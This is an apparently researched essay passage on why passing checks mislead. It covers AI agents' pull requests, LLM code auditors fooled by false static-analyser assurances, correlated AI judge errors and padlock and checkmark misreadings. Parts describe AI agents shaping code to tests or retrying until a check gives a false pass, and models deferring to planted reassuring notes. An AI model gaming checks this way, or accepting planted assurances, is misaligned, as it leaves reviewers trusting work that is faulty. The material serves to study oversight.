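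They also read 770 comments on test files, half from before adoption and half from after. Of these, 54.8% suggested improvements to tests that already worked, for example to their naming or indentation. Automatic style checks could replace some of these comments. Another 5.5% pointed out defects, and these fell from roughly 28 before adoption to 14 after. Style checks can't account for that fall, although a test across all categories of comment found no significant change (p = 0.184).

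Reviewers began with the test file in about a quarter of cases both before and after adoption. If they became less thorough with tests, they did so after looking at the production code, where most of them had always started.

The drop in Pandas and Spark coincides with the adoption of GitHub Actions but may have other causes. Both projects adopted it in the second half of 2019, so the following year included the start of the pandemic. A project may also have run its tests on another CI service before, in which case its reviewers were already used to green marks. The decline is real and involves the kind of reading that CI cannot do, but it is still unclear how much of it is due to the green mark.

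### Approving the work of AI agents

The way people review code might also shift gradually as they see one change after another turn out well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in people who review pull requests written and submitted by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They used public records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over about seven months in 2025.

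Researchers sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' work at that point. Reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of reviews in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced. Between these groups, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the average number of words in these comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5.

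The 14.5-point difference probably overstates how much a typical reviewer changed. Of the 400 people, 52 had done 50 or more reviews, and if their reviews make up most of the last group, the comparison is partly between different people. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

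Reviewers' approval rate for code by agents rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, which could mean that reviewers were getting careless or that the code was getting better. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, since their approval rate for code by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by nine or ten points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the change was in the reviewers. But all of these agents received updates during 2025, so their code could also have improved.

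Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments, which tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely, so the drop in comments points to habituation. But a review that approves a change has fewer faults to list, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. It is also reasonable to inspect work less closely when it has proved reliable, just as Meyer's rule allows people to rely on a checker whose passes are nearly always right.

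The median delay between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question either, because presumably nobody was looking at the code for most of that time.

Observational data can't separate these explanations unless the researchers know how good the code was, and Yu and colleagues say they had no direct measure of that. An experiment could, for instance by slipping changes with known faults into reviewers' queues early and late in the period. If reviewers caught fewer of the late ones, better code could not be the reason.

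The study also measures how people get used to agents, not how they respond to green marks. The review records it describes contain the reviewer, the agent, the decision, the time and details of the pull request, and the analysis does not separate changes that passed the tests from changes that failed them. Agents and green marks probably go together, since an agent that can run a project's tests can keep working until they pass, or shape its code to them. A reviewer who comes to expect good work from Copilot may therefore be responding to its name, to the green marks or to both. The film readers in the British study seem to have learned similarly that X-rays without marks nearly always belonged to healthy women. Whatever the cause, reviewers who comment less also get less practice at finding faults.

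### When an AI has already reviewed the code

Many projects now also have an AI model review changes. Unlike CI, the model comments on particular lines in ordinary language, and it can look for faults that no test covers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) summarises a controlled experiment that gave such reviews to expert developers. The AI's comments redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor problems. They did not find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident in their reviews.

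As with the marks on a mammogram, if most of an AI's comments concern small matters, people will find small matters. By this summary, the developers were no worse at finding serious faults with the AI than without it, so the experiment did not show the kind of loss that Alberdi and colleagues found among film readers. It does show that extra findings are a poor measure of whether a review has become safer.

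Current models may do better than the ones in that experiment. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked AI models to review the changes without mentioning the bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed until after the change was merged.

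The benchmark tests the AI alone, so it doesn't measure what a developer does with five comments when only one describes a serious bug. In a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, which Yang and colleagues also cite, developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

The best model still missed more than a quarter of the bugs. AI reviewers as a group did worse on another 800 changes from one company's private code, with drops of up to 25.5%, partly because finding bugs in that code more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. An AI review that contains nothing alarming is a kind of pass, but the developer who reads it still won't know whether the code has a bug.

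### When the reviewer is an AI model

Yang and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers were sometimes misled by comments in the code or descriptions of what a change did. This suggests that a model may respond to a passing check much as people do, which matters because developers often give a model a static analyser's output when asking it to judge code.

Liu and Gao (2026) tested this directly in *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study that used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a known security flaw and the same function after developers had fixed it. Many of the flaws were missing checks. For example, a function may read item n from a list without first checking that the list has that many items, so an attacker who controls n can make the program read memory that it shouldn't.

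Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that produces short notes about such operations. Some notes are assurances that a condition always holds at that point in the code, and others are concerns that something may be missing. Liu and Gao then asked AI models whether each function was vulnerable, varying only the notes. Sometimes the notes were true. In other cases, a vulnerable function came with false assurances that the missing check was there, or a fixed function came with a false alarm that its check was missing. A model could have disproved each false note by reading the function itself. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, but line 12 only returned an error value.

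In 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies, true notes barely helped. Accuracy rose by only two percentage points in the two configurations that saw all of the analyser's true notes. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes about the relevant operations were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. Two other models, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, each lost 19 points, the largest drop in the study. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and deepseek-chat was more accurate on fixed functions with a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%).

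The models' written answers suggest why. The next table gives results for five models. The second column shows how the share of vulnerable functions each model found changed when it was given false assurances instead of true notes. The last two columns show how often each model's answers disputed a false note.

| Model | Change in flaws found | Disputed false assurances | Disputed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
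| kimi-k3 | −19 points | 24% | 61% |
| deepseek-v4-pro (29 functions) | −14 points | 7% | 26% |
| deepseek-chat | −11 points | 28% | 80% |
| qwen-plus | −1 point | 45% | 36% |
| deepseek-flash | +4 points | 14% | 49% |

Four of the five models disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances. A model given a false alarm typically went to the line in question, found the check and concluded that the alarm was wrong, but it tended to repeat a false assurance as fact and move on. The film readers in the simulated screening programme also corrected many of the AI's false alarms. An alarm at least gives both people and models a place to look.

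The exception, qwen-plus, checked the assurances and was not misled by them. Deepseek-flash wasn't misled either, although it hardly ever disputed them. It called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so a false assurance had little effect on how many flaws it found. Because accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model defers to its notes, Liu and Gao devised a two-part measure that depends less on how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

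assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)

The assurance shift is measured on the vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on the fixed ones. Each is how far a false note moves the model towards the note's claim, so a negative value means that the note moved the model away from it. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift, which would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally.

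The researchers settled on this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. The seventh, kimi-k2.6, called nearly every function vulnerable, and neither kind of note moved it much.

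When deepseek-chat missed a false assurance in the main experiment, the usual reason was probably that it hadn't checked the note against the code. When Liu and Gao asked it to do nothing except check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. False assurances may also be harder to disprove, because the model has to establish that a check doesn't exist, while to refute an alarm it has to find one that does. A function often had several false notes, and the model refuted all of them less often when they were assurances.

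Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The instructions described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which amounts to telling the models to believe the notes. That can't fully explain their trust in the assurances, because the same instructions applied to alarms, which the models disputed. The assurances were also more specific than a green mark on a pull request, since they claimed that a particular line contained a particular check. The researchers made up the false notes, so the results don't show how often a real analyser gives false assurances. All the models came from Chinese companies and most ran without extended reasoning, so Claude Opus 5 and its American competitors might behave differently.

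Liu and Gao then looked for ways to make the models check assurances. Presenting each assurance as a claim for the model to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose this wording, but only from 38% to 45% on other functions, a difference that could be due to chance. Printing the cited line of code next to the assurance didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted it. Removing the assurances didn't improve detection where they had been false, and it made the model miss more flaws where they had been true.

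Separating the checking from the judging worked better. In one request, the model checked every note against the code and quoted the lines that confirmed or refuted it. In the next, it judged the function with a list of the refuted notes. Liu and Gao fixed this procedure in advance and tried it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes did not change. In earlier trials, leaving out the refuted notes without mentioning them had helped only half as much, so the model seems to benefit from being told explicitly that the analyser was wrong.

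With qwen-plus, the same procedure raised the detection rate from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.13). With true notes, the detection rate fell by five points, which was also not significant. The procedure doubles the number of requests, and so far it has clearly improved detection only with deepseek-chat.

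## How users misread what a check covers

A static analyser gives false assurance when it misses a fault it was meant to detect. People also draw wrong conclusions from accurate passes, because they assume a pass covers something the checker never tested.

Coverage is like a grid, with a row for each property that matters and a column for each part of the work. A check fills in some of the cells. A reader can mistake the tested property for another, assume the pass covers parts the checker never examined, or treat a filled cell as certain even though the test is sometimes wrong. In the citation example, the checker filled in one row, "the source exists", for 40 references.

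### The browser padlock

Web browsers have shown a padlock since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, and later placed it next to the site's address. It appears when a page loads over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the browser and the site so that nobody in between can read or alter it. The padlock doesn't indicate whether the people who run the site are honest, and a fake bank with an encrypted connection gets one too.

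In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant, and let them tick several answers. Of these users, 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked "the connection to the website is secure", and 51% thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% ticked the connection and nothing else.

The 11% figure may understate how many people understand HTTPS, because someone who knows exactly what it does might still tick "the website is secure", a loose but defensible answer. The 30% who left out the connection more clearly mistook one property for another. In a British survey of 528 web users, more than half of them with a university degree, Fiona Carroll of Cardiff Metropolitan University and her colleagues reported that 5% understood the padlock.

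Before the Google researchers asked what the padlock meant, they showed the same people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Each person was randomly shown a version with the padlock, a neutral settings icon in its place, or no icon. Everyone then said whether they would probably continue with an order and explained how they had judged the shop.

| Icon | Would continue | Would continue, among those who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who did not |
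|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 21% | about 63% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 61% |

The last figure in the middle row follows from the others, since 23% of that group mentioned the missing padlock and 0.23 × 21% + 0.77 × 63% is about 53%. People who didn't mention the padlock were equally willing to buy in all three versions, but it strongly affected the 23% to 44% of each group who did mention it. Within the padlock group, people who mentioned the padlock and misunderstood it were also more likely to call the shop trustworthy than people who mentioned it and understood it (88% against 75%).

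People were only saying what they would do after seeing a picture, and a question about security probably made them look for a padlock. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and co-authors, which von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe, everyone typed their password into a simulated banking site even after the researchers had removed the padlock. Real shoppers may therefore care less about a missing padlock than the table suggests. However, seeing a padlock can still mislead them. Ma and co-authors, whom the Google researchers also cite, found that more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

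Google redesigned the padlock icon in 2016 because users misunderstood it, but the survey showed that most still did. Google then decided to drop the padlock, and the Chrome team's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) explains why. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, so the padlock may have been a rough sign of a serious business. By 2023 more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, as did nearly all phishing sites, so the padlock no longer distinguished honest sites from dishonest ones. Chrome 117, due in September 2023, was to replace it with a settings icon, which the team chose partly because it does not imply "trustworthy".

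Chrome still warns people when a connection is not encrypted, so the only sign that a site has passed the check is now the absence of a warning. This leaves no badge for people to mistake for a sign of honesty, but experiments with news headlines show that people can misread the absence of a warning too.

### The blue checkmark on X

The test behind the browser padlock stayed much the same while the web changed. The social network X, formerly Twitter, changed the requirements for its blue checkmark but kept the same mark.

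Twitter, since renamed X, used to give the checkmark to accounts after confirming who ran them, but now sells it as part of a subscription. In a preliminary finding, the European Commission (2024) told X that this design deceives users because anyone can subscribe to obtain "verified" status and other platforms don't use such marks this way. In December 2025 the Commission decided that X had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined it €120 million for X's checkmark design, advertising archive and treatment of researchers (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

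*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) summarises the Commission's reasoning, which became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision. The Commission objected that X had replaced identity checks before granting the badge with a process that reacts, at least in part, to impersonation afterwards, while keeping the old programme's look and wording. X staff did review applications, but the Commission calculated that they spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account. A user who remembers the old rule would take the checkmark to mean that the account belongs to the person named, but it now shows roughly that someone paid and that a brief review raised no objection.

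This is a legal finding about a design, whereas the padlock survey measured what people believed. X rejects the finding. In February 2026 the company appealed to the EU's General Court and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial", according to Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (2026). The United States has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X has still promised changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists improvements to the advertising archive and to researchers' access to data. X had also submitted proposals on the checkmark, according to media reports mentioned in *EU Proceedings Against X* by Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

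Unlike an icon in a browser, the paid checkmark on X comes with more prominent placement for the subscriber's replies, especially on more expensive plans. An impersonator who buys the badge therefore appears to have a confirmed identity and also reaches more people.

### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

When people misread a mark, it becomes valuable to those who could not earn the reputation it suggests. If shoppers take a seal as proof of honesty but the issuer barely checks, a dishonest shop gains more from the seal than a shop that customers already trust.

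In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without trust seals, using separate safety data to identify the untrustworthy ones. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, so it can't be explained just by shops being both riskier than hobby pages and more likely to seek seals. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without one.

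The comparison with BBBOnline ties the result to how carefully the issuer checks, and shows that a seal doesn't have to attract bad sites. Edelman's account of TRUSTe's laxity gained support in 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case alleging that the company had skipped its promised annual recertification in more than 1,000 instances. The case supports the mechanism but not the size of the gap, which comes from the web of the 2000s and one measure of trustworthiness, so it would be a mistake to apply the "twice as likely" figure to today's seals.

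The padlock went through a milder version of the same process. Phishing sites had good reason to get one, and almost all of them did after HTTPS became the norm. Their connections really were encrypted, so the checker made no errors, but its passes became less useful because so many phishing sites were getting them.

### Headlines without a warning

Some checks mark only failures, so readers have to work out whether an unmarked item passed or was never checked.

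In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues studied this with news headlines. Social networks had begun to put warnings on stories that fact-checkers disputed. Fact-checkers can't keep up with everything that people post, so most false stories carry no warning. The researchers suspected that warnings on some false headlines would make those without warnings more believable.

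In one experiment, 5,271 people recruited online rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and another saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but they also increased belief in the headlines without one, compared with the group that saw no warnings.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, they would consider sharing about 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without warnings.

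If fact-checkers label a fraction f of false headlines, people share 16f + 36(1 − f) percent of all false headlines, which is below the original 30% only if f is greater than 0.3. By this rough calculation, labelling less than about 30% of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. This assumes that sharing of unlabelled headlines rises by the same six percentage points however many others are labelled, which is probably too pessimistic when labels are rare.

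Part of the effect is reasonable. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 40% of the false ones. Of the 80 unlabelled headlines, 50 are true, so a reader who knows these figures should raise the probability that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 62.5%. If fact-checkers label only 2% of the false ones, 99 headlines are unlabelled and the probability rises only to 50.5%. The paper makes the same general point with a formal model. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how much the fact-checkers have examined, which they can't tell from an unlabelled headline.

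Pennycook and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a third group, which saw warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones. These labels let readers tell headlines that had passed a check from those that had not been checked, and the implied truth effect disappeared. People in this group would have shared about 27% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly less than the 30% in the group without any labels.

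Another experiment from the same period, reported in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* by Katherine Clayton, Spencer Blair and colleagues (2020), did not find the implied truth effect. "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not change belief in the untagged headlines, true or false. A general warning about misleading articles made people doubt true headlines as well, which is the opposite of the implied truth effect. The effect therefore seems to be small and to depend on the circumstances, perhaps on whether readers notice that some headlines have labels and wonder about the rest.

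The padlock survey also suggests that few people consciously treat the absence of a warning as a pass. Only 6% of respondents mentioned the absence of a browser warning when they explained why they trusted the shop. But the absence of a warning can influence people who wouldn't cite it as a reason, as seems to have happened in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

### Citations attached to AI answers

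A citation gives readers evidence they can check. A reader who sees the link, assumes it supports the sentence, and moves on is treating the citation as a passed check.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people put questions to a commercial chatbot and attached no citations, one citation or five to its answers. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

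The last result may have occurred because people who already doubted an answer were the ones who checked its citations, or because checking showed them that a citation had nothing to do with the answer. Either way, the extra trust didn't depend on what the citations contained, so for people who didn't open them, it must have come from seeing them.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom open such links. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed one month of browsing by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. Many searches are about trivial matters, where it makes sense not to check. Still, people will rarely find errors through links they almost never open, even if the links lead to the right pages.

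*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across the 18 studies it reviews, source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to verify, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. The experiment by Irons and colleagues fits this account, since people given an AI explanation accepted far more wrong answers than people given the relevant paragraphs.

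The two findings are compatible because Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while the studies in the review mostly measured whether people used it. Someone can trust an answer more because it has links and still catch an error by following one of them. The content of the sources also matters, because a good source can help a reader who opens it spot a wrong answer. Readers who don't open the sources get the same reassurance from random ones.

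The review also shows how little researchers know about what people do between seeing a citation and using the answer. By its own classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined whether people verified anything and two whether they were sceptical. Asking people how they feel about a tool is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In one experiment the review covers, by Spatharioti and co-authors, people researched cars with either an AI search tool or a conventional search engine. They were more satisfied with the AI tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

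A general reminder that the answer might be wrong does little to stop people from treating a citation as a guarantee. Readers who know that AI makes mistakes still have to decide whether a particular cited sentence is one of them. In one reviewed experiment, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

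Courts have been less forgiving than the readers in these experiments. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filings with citations invented by AI, treating the fault as the lawyer's failure to verify them. A lawyer vouches for the citations in a legal filing, whatever tool produced them.

### What fits into a single mark

A mark that is either present or absent carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. It carries that much only if a pass and a failure are equally likely. When 95% of pages have a padlock, seeing whether a given page has one yields an average of about 0.29 bits:

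−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

Describing what a check covers takes much more information than reporting whether the work passed. If ten properties of a piece of work might matter to its readers, a checker could test any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of them. Identifying the combination takes ten bits, and describing which parts of the work the checker examined and how often its test is wrong takes more.

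When a mark doesn't show exactly what was checked, users guess from other cues, including the picture itself. Friedman and co-authors pointed out in 2002 that a padlock suggests a place that someone has made safe, whereas HTTPS protects information on its way to that place. Users also draw on the mark's history, as with a checkmark that used to follow an identity check. Their own needs probably matter too. Shoppers want to know whether a shop will cheat them, so they tend to read any sign of security as an answer to that question.

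Designers can show more than a pass or fail, and later sections discuss displays that show coverage. More detail doesn't automatically help, though, as the final part of the padlock survey shows. All respondents saw the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon in Chrome. It states that the connection is secure and gives access to details of the site's certificate and cookies. The wording is accurate and names the property the browser tested.

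People found the panel reassuring whichever icon they had seen before. The researchers regard this as a reason to move security information from the icon to the panel, which has room to explain it. But a phishing site with HTTPS would get the same line about its connection. People who are reassured by that line when deciding whether to trust a shop are still treating a statement about the connection as evidence about the shop. Formal proofs can mislead in the same way, since the theorem a proof checker has verified may not be the one readers have in mind.

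## What a pass is worth in numbers

Even when someone knows exactly which property a checker tests, how far they should trust a pass depends on how often the work was wrong before the check, how many of the errors the checker catches, and how often it fails correct work. Those three figures are enough to calculate how many errors remain in the passed work. A few more figures show whether people who use the checker miss fewer errors than people who don't.

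### The error rate after a pass

Let e be the share of the work that contains an error, s the share of that faulty work the checker catches, and f the share of correct work it fails by mistake. False passes then make up e(1 − s) of all the work, and correct passes make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the share of false passes among all passes:

residual error rate = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

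Suppose a checker receives 1,000 reports, of which 10% contain an error. It catches 80% of the faulty reports and fails 5% of the correct ones. It therefore passes 20 of the 100 faulty reports and 855 of the 900 correct ones. In total it passes 875 reports, and 20 of them, or about 2.3%, contain an error.

The same checker leaves a different error rate when the authors are better or worse.

| Reports with an error before the check | Passed reports with an error |
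|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.2% |

A pass multiplies the odds of an error (the number of faulty reports for each correct one) by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about 0.21 for this checker, whoever wrote the reports. A passed report from authors who get half their reports wrong is therefore more likely to contain an error than an unchecked report from authors who get one in ten wrong.

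Catching more errors lowers the error rate in passed work much more than raising fewer false alarms does. If the checker caught 90% of errors, that rate would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%, but removing every false alarm would lower it only to 2.2%. If a checker fails faulty and correct work equally often, the work it passes has the same error rate as the work it was given.

The figure for s has to be measured against every error that matters to the reader. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the kinds of error it tests for, but these make up only half of all errors. Then s is 40%, and the residual error rate is 6.6%. In the citation example, s may be close to 100% for invented sources, but it is zero for real sources that don't support the claim. A false pass looks like any other pass, so estimating s requires planting errors or auditing a sample of passes.

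### Whether people miss fewer errors with the checker

The residual error rate describes the work before anyone reads it. A reader will find some of the remaining errors, but fewer than if there had been no checker. Let m0 be the share of errors that people miss without a checker, mf the share they miss when the checker has flagged the error, and mp the share they miss when it has passed the work. With the checker, people miss s × mf + (1 − s) × mp of all errors. This is less than m0 only if

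s > (mp − m0) / (mp − mf)

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed 49.1% of errors without the software (m0), 8.3% when it flagged the error (mf) and 77.8% when it was on but didn't flag the error (mp). The software therefore had to catch 28.7/69.5, or about 41%, of the errors to break even. It caught the wrong medicine in half of the scenarios where it was on, so students with the software missed about 43% of the errors, six points fewer than without it. In Drew and colleagues' study of simulated X-rays, the same three miss rates were 19%, 3% and 44%, which puts the break-even point at 61%. Their aid marked 75% of the targets, so it helped overall.

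The 41% break-even point counts only omission errors. In each scenario where the software passed the wrong medicine, it also gave a false alarm, which may have increased the 77.8%. Many students left out a safe medicine after that alarm. If that error counts the same as prescribing a harmful medicine, students made 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with incorrect ones. On that count, the break-even point rises to about 67%, and software that was right only half the time did more harm than good.

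Lyell and colleagues also chose at random which errors the software would catch, so the errors it caught were no easier to find than the ones it missed. Real checkers probably catch more of the easy ones. In the British mammography study, readers without the software found a much larger share of the cancers it had marked correctly than of those it had left unmarked. When people would have found most of the flagged errors anyway, each catch prevents fewer misses than in the prescribing experiment.

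Still, the students' miss rates give a rough estimate for the 1,000 reports. Without the checker, readers would miss 49 of the 100 errors. With it, they would miss 6.6 of the 80 that it flags and 15.6 of the 20 that it passes, or about 22 in all. If they read passed reports as carefully as unchecked ones, they would miss about 16. The checker more than halves the missed errors, even though people read less carefully after a pass. Most of the errors they still miss are in reports that passed.

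### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of the 20% that the first missed, and 4% of the errors remain. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% remain, the same as with one checker.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share q of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical), the share that both miss is

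q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each checker misses 20% of errors (q) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, 12% of errors get past both checkers, three times as many as if the checkers were independent.

AI models are an obvious choice for a second check, but two models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

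Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would share more errors than random choice predicts. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Consulting two of the best models therefore gives a less independent second opinion than a user might hope.

Kim and colleagues also tested AI judges by using one model's answers as the answer key to grade the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. These false passes went more often to models from the judge's own company.

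The best models of 2026 still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the preferred answer was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

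The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the three models, the effective number of independent judges is 1.4. For a group of ten judges (five smaller open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt), the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about five for this group. It measures how much statistical evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The ten small judges were right only 63% of the time on average, so some of their independence probably came from guessing.

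Choosing judges from different companies didn't help. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). When Hossain and colleagues combined frontier and small models, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

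Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of these correlations. When the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to make the same error, and these cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of very accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of the errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared. That comparison had only 46 questions, but all four models were wrong on six of them.

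In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

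A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one of the decision models, even when their instructions warned of a weakness that the decision model's maker had disclosed. The study couldn't determine why.

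These tasks all differ somewhat from looking for errors in a document or a program, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But a second model's agreement is clearly weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. A test that runs the code, or a person who knows the subject, is more likely to catch what an AI judge misses, because their errors have different causes from the judge's.

### Trying again until the check passes

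When a check fails, an AI agent can easily change its work and submit it again. Each new attempt gives it another chance to get the work right or to get a false pass.

Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks and can solve only half of them. On a solvable task, each try has a 60% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 30% chance of failing the check. On an unsolvable task, each try has a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and otherwise fails. After one try at each task, 40 have passed, of which 30 are right. If the agent retries each task until it passes, six in seven of the solvable tasks end up right and all the unsolvable ones end up wrong, so about 43 of the 100 passes are right.

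| Tries allowed | Tasks passed | Passed and right | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 3 | 62 | 42 | 67% |
| 10 | 83 | 43 | 52% |
| No limit | 100 | 43 | 43% |

Retrying produces more correct work, but nearly all of the gain comes in the first three tries. After that, the agent mostly adds false passes. A pass on the first try is correct 75% of the time, on the second 60%, on the third 37.5%, and on the fourth about 18%. The check is equally strict each time, but by the fourth try, few of the remaining tasks are solvable. Someone who sees only the final green mark can't tell these passes apart, so it helps to show the number of tries beside it.

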